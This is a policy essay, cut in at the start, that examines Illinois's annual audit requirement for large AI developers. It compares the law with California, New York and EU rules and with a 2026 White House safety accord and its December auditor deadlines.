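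Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the Gujarat reform at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300. An AI version would be far more expensive. Having a second team repeat a fifth of a $1 million audit might add $200,000, plus the cost of the time the team needed to learn the company's systems. A leading developer could easily afford this, but the second team would be unavailable for other audits while it did the checking, and each extra team would need access to the developer's secrets.

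## Illinois's audit law and the White House accord

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require large AI developers to hire an auditor every year, even if no one has accused them of wrongdoing. Facebook had to hire an assessor only after the FTC had accused it of deceiving its users. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary from the law firm Skadden, note that California and New York already had safety laws for such developers, but that only Illinois requires an annual independent audit.

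### Which developers need an audit

The duty applies to any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

A start-up with a powerful model and little revenue therefore does not have to be audited. The computing threshold may be the larger gap, because a developer that found a more efficient training method could build a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 calculations, and its safety framework would not have to cover that model.

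Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and have to begin audits that April. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little history to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first published report may not appear until 2029.

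### What the auditor checks and may see

The auditor tests whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the act. Under that section, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, internal governance, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also:

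- review the framework every year;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model;
- send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance.

Because following the framework is one of these duties, the audit is mostly a compliance review. But the auditor must also write a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior people are in charge of carrying out the rules and have the power to do so. An honest assessment of senior people's role and power would have been useful at OpenAI in 2023 and at Meta in 2024.

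Levi and colleagues write that the audit covers the developer's obligations under the whole act. The statute's wording is narrower, referring to "the requirements of this Section", and the rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections. On a literal reading, a developer could fail to report an incident and still get a clean audit. Section 17 supports the broader reading. It lets developers follow certain federal rules instead, but only if those rules require equivalent audits that cover incident reporting, so legislators may have thought that their own audit covered it too.

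The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. That should include committee minutes and approval messages, because an auditor would need them to judge whether a safety officer has real power. But the act doesn't say who decides what is necessary, and it doesn't mention interviews or direct access to models. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but they would make it hard to compare hundreds of approvals with hundreds of test files.

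### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. No official has to approve the choice, and the developer can keep the same firm indefinitely. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety.

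The ban on result-based fees doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient firm the next year, so auditors still have the incentive to be lenient that the Gujarat experiment removed. The act also doesn't define "financial interest". Owning the developer's shares presumably counts, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract does.

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to a detailed body of written rules. No comparable rules exist for AI safety decisions. Krywko reports that evaluation methods are falling behind AI systems, and if that continues, there may still be no such rules by 2028. The act also doesn't specify whether the auditor should give limited or reasonable assurance. Two developers could therefore both say they had undergone the Illinois audit, even if one had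 commissioned a few weeks of reading and the other a year of testing.

### What the public and the state receive

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the method and the kinds of information they reviewed. An insurer should probably read the explanation of the method first, because it would show whether the auditor tested the company's claims or only asked about them.

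Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor confirm that the summary is fair, but the law doesn't require this. A badly misleading summary could still break the rule against false statements.

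The emergency agency and the attorney general can ask for access to the audit report, but the company's redactions still apply. Another section exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. In an ordinary year, though, officials would see no more of the audit than the public does. This seems a mistake, because they are well placed to judge whether a redaction was justified and could keep the redacted material confidential.

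The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. If it redacts any other document it publishes under the act, it must keep the information it removed for five years. But the act doesn't require developers to keep the minutes, drafts or objections behind a decision. A company whose log contained only final approvals could comply, unless it had promised in its framework to record more.

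Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs at least as much as the maximum first penalty, so a company that skipped the audit might pay no more than it saved, though it would also face bad publicity. The same penalties apply to a company that breaks its own framework. An auditor who reports a deviation may therefore give the attorney general a case, and developers have another reason to write frameworks that are hard to break.

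### A weak framework, followed faithfully

Suppose Larkmoor had promised from the start to hold back only models that complete at least 60% of its 200 simulated break-ins. In 2028, its new model, L5, completes 110, or 55%. The safety committee reads the full results and votes to release L5. Staff log every step, and the company publishes everything the law requires.

| Question | What the auditor could certify | What would stay open |
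|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The approval and test records match the original files | Very little, if the auditor saw the originals |
| Completeness | Every release the auditor found has an approval | Whether the auditor saw enough systems to find an unlogged release |
| Authority | Larkmoor put a senior person in charge, with power to stop L5 | Whether that person would have used the power against the chief executive's wishes |
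| Adherence | L5 scored below the threshold and went on sale with the promised safeguards | Whether Larkmoor changed the safeguards after the audit |
| Soundness | The framework contains a threshold and explains how Larkmoor tests for it | Whether anyone should sell a model that can complete 110 break-ins |

The auditor could truthfully report that Larkmoor had substantially complied. The act requires a company to describe its thresholds but sets no minimum for them. The framework must also cover how the company incorporates national and international standards. Larkmoor might write that it had considered existing standards and found none suitable, and an auditor would have trouble calling that a violation. The act does ask auditors to make recommendations, but these concern how to improve compliance rather than the threshold itself.

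The rule against misleading statements gives the auditor one way to address soundness, because it is part of Section 10. If Larkmoor told customers that L5 posed little risk, but an internal memo warned that L5 could help attackers shut down a power grid, an auditor who had read both should report a possible violation. METR similarly compared Anthropic's public and private estimates. But the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor would have no violation to report if Larkmoor's managers sincerely believed, with some basis, that 60% was safe.

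The act would have done more about L3, which Larkmoor released the day after it raised the threshold. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so Larkmoor could have waited until about four weeks after L3 went on sale. But it would have had to disclose the change, and investors would then have learned the order of events, though not that Duarte had objected.

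### California, New York and the European Union

Much of the Illinois act follows California's SB 53, which also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, explain material changes within 30 days, and keep unredacted versions of redacted documents for five years. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk as well. New York's RAISE Act likewise requires developers to publish safety documents and forbids them to mislead people about those documents.

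The three laws differ more on incidents. According to Levi and colleagues, developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours in Illinois and New York, and within 15 days in California. New York's definition of a catastrophe starts at 100 people killed or seriously injured, compared with more than 50 in the other two states.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that New York should not fill the gap in its law by letting developers choose their own assessors. It predicts that, even with conflict-of-interest rules, this would reproduce biases that have led to serious failures in other industries. Illinois has more or less adopted this arrangement.

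The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and model reports, largely unredacted, and keep their safety documentation for ten years. They have to publish only summaries, and only when doing so helps to assess or reduce risk. EU officials therefore see much more than Illinois officials will, though the European public may see less than the public in Illinois. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the code also requires independent assessments in some cases. These assessments cover a model's risks, so they would not normally establish who approved its release or whether anyone objected.

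### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why California's legislators did not set the thresholds themselves. AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives public bodies some power to check. The disclosures should help legislators write better rules later.

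Anthropic's history supports this argument. Its 2023 policy required full tests every three months, a schedule the company abandoned about a year later. If a legislature had copied that policy into law, every developer might still have to follow the schedule, because statutes take much longer to change than company policies.

But the approach depends on someone verifying that companies follow their frameworks. California relies largely on incident reports, whistleblowers and the threat of fines, and its officials may not know that a company has broken its framework unless somebody tells them. Illinois's audit provides part of the missing verification. The Carnegie report itself says that SB 53 should not be the last word, and that California needs more capable evaluators and better information about serious incidents.

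The report also discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. They moved after finishing their work on the report, so the moves are weak evidence of bias. But they do suggest that few people understand these laws well enough to write about them, let alone audit companies under them.

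### Registering and licensing auditors

Illinois requires auditors to be competent but doesn't keep a list of competent auditors. California and Virginia have started to address this problem, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on several of the bills.

- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups, which will develop standards and procedures for independent auditors.
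- California's AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and bans anyone who has not registered from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

The Transparency Coalition describes California's two measures as a licensing process, but a registry is weaker than a licence. A state can refuse a licence to someone who fails an exam or has a record of careless work, whereas a registry may show only who is in business. How useful California's registry is will depend on the standards the working groups produce. Virginia has so far only asked for advice on creating a licence.

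California's registry could still affect audits under the Illinois act. Several leading developers are based in California, so an auditor who examines their records there may have to register with California to do work that Illinois requires.

The Transparency Coalition also argues that auditors have reputations to lose, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But Andersen approved them despite having a great reputation to protect. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the PCAOB to inspect the auditors of listed companies. None of the three states has yet created an equivalent for AI.

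### What six companies promised the White House

The largest developers may have auditors well before 2028. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers that each company should establish:

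1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

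This structure is sensible, and ambitious for some of the companies. A few months earlier, for example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no board power over deployment at Meta. The committee would hear directly from auditors, which might have helped Blue Bell's directors, whose managers told them only the good news. The accord also covers any unintended hacking by a model, which makes it broader than the Illinois act in one respect. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

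The auditor checks only whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so Larkmoor's 60% threshold would pass here too. None of the four layers requires a company to keep records of its release decisions or to publish the auditor's findings.

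The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models", although the accord asks companies to invite outsiders in.

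Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start, and the text allows for its measures to become law later. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Existing law may provide a little of that liability, since a company that publicly promises an audit and then misrepresents the result might face an FTC deception case, as Facebook did over privacy. But Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

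A developer can't use the accord to avoid the Illinois audit. The act accepts compliance with federal rules in place of its own requirements only if those rules require incident reports and audits that are at least as strict, and the accord creates no federal rules. A later federal law could change that, or override state laws altogether. Levi and colleagues point out that Illinois passed its act against strong opposition from the Trump administration, which has until 2028 to stop the first audit.

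### The December timetable

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials from Trump's AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI, which it owns.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety-monitoring team inside the company | 31 December 2026 |
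| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Awkwardly, companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have the standards the auditor would check. An auditor hired early could point out weaknesses while they are still easy to fix, but one who helps write the standards in January may later have to judge their own work.

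The board committees may have little to review. Stan notes that the companies set no date for auditors to finish. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December, the committee could meet 31 days later, possibly before even a basic audit was finished. The promise about the board is also weaker than the others. The White House says only that the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

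By early December, none of the six appeared to have named an auditor under the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI might say they already have one, since the September text allows an "auditor or evaluator" and both companies have brought in outside evaluators. It is unclear whether that would satisfy the December promise to "hire an external auditor". METR, one of those evaluators, is unpaid and has said it is not acting as an auditor.

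### What the accord leaves undefined

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, welcomes the accord but objects that it leaves a serious gap by not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls and give it a narrow task, and customers could then mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

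Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent checks on the assessors. Schellman would profit from such rules because it sells accredited AI assurance, as the article says. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Both have an obvious interest, but the four layers do lack a definition of an auditor or of independence.

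Rules written by established audit firms could create a different problem by favouring firms that are good at checking procedures over small research groups that understand the models. Desai accepts that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither qualifies someone to assess everything.

Two weeks before the accord, the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cited a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

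The objection about neglected harms applies to both the Illinois act and the White House accord. The accord's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the Illinois act covers only large-scale disasters. Meta's rules on romantic chats with children would probably have fallen outside both, so an auditor could have approved the company's compliance without reading them.
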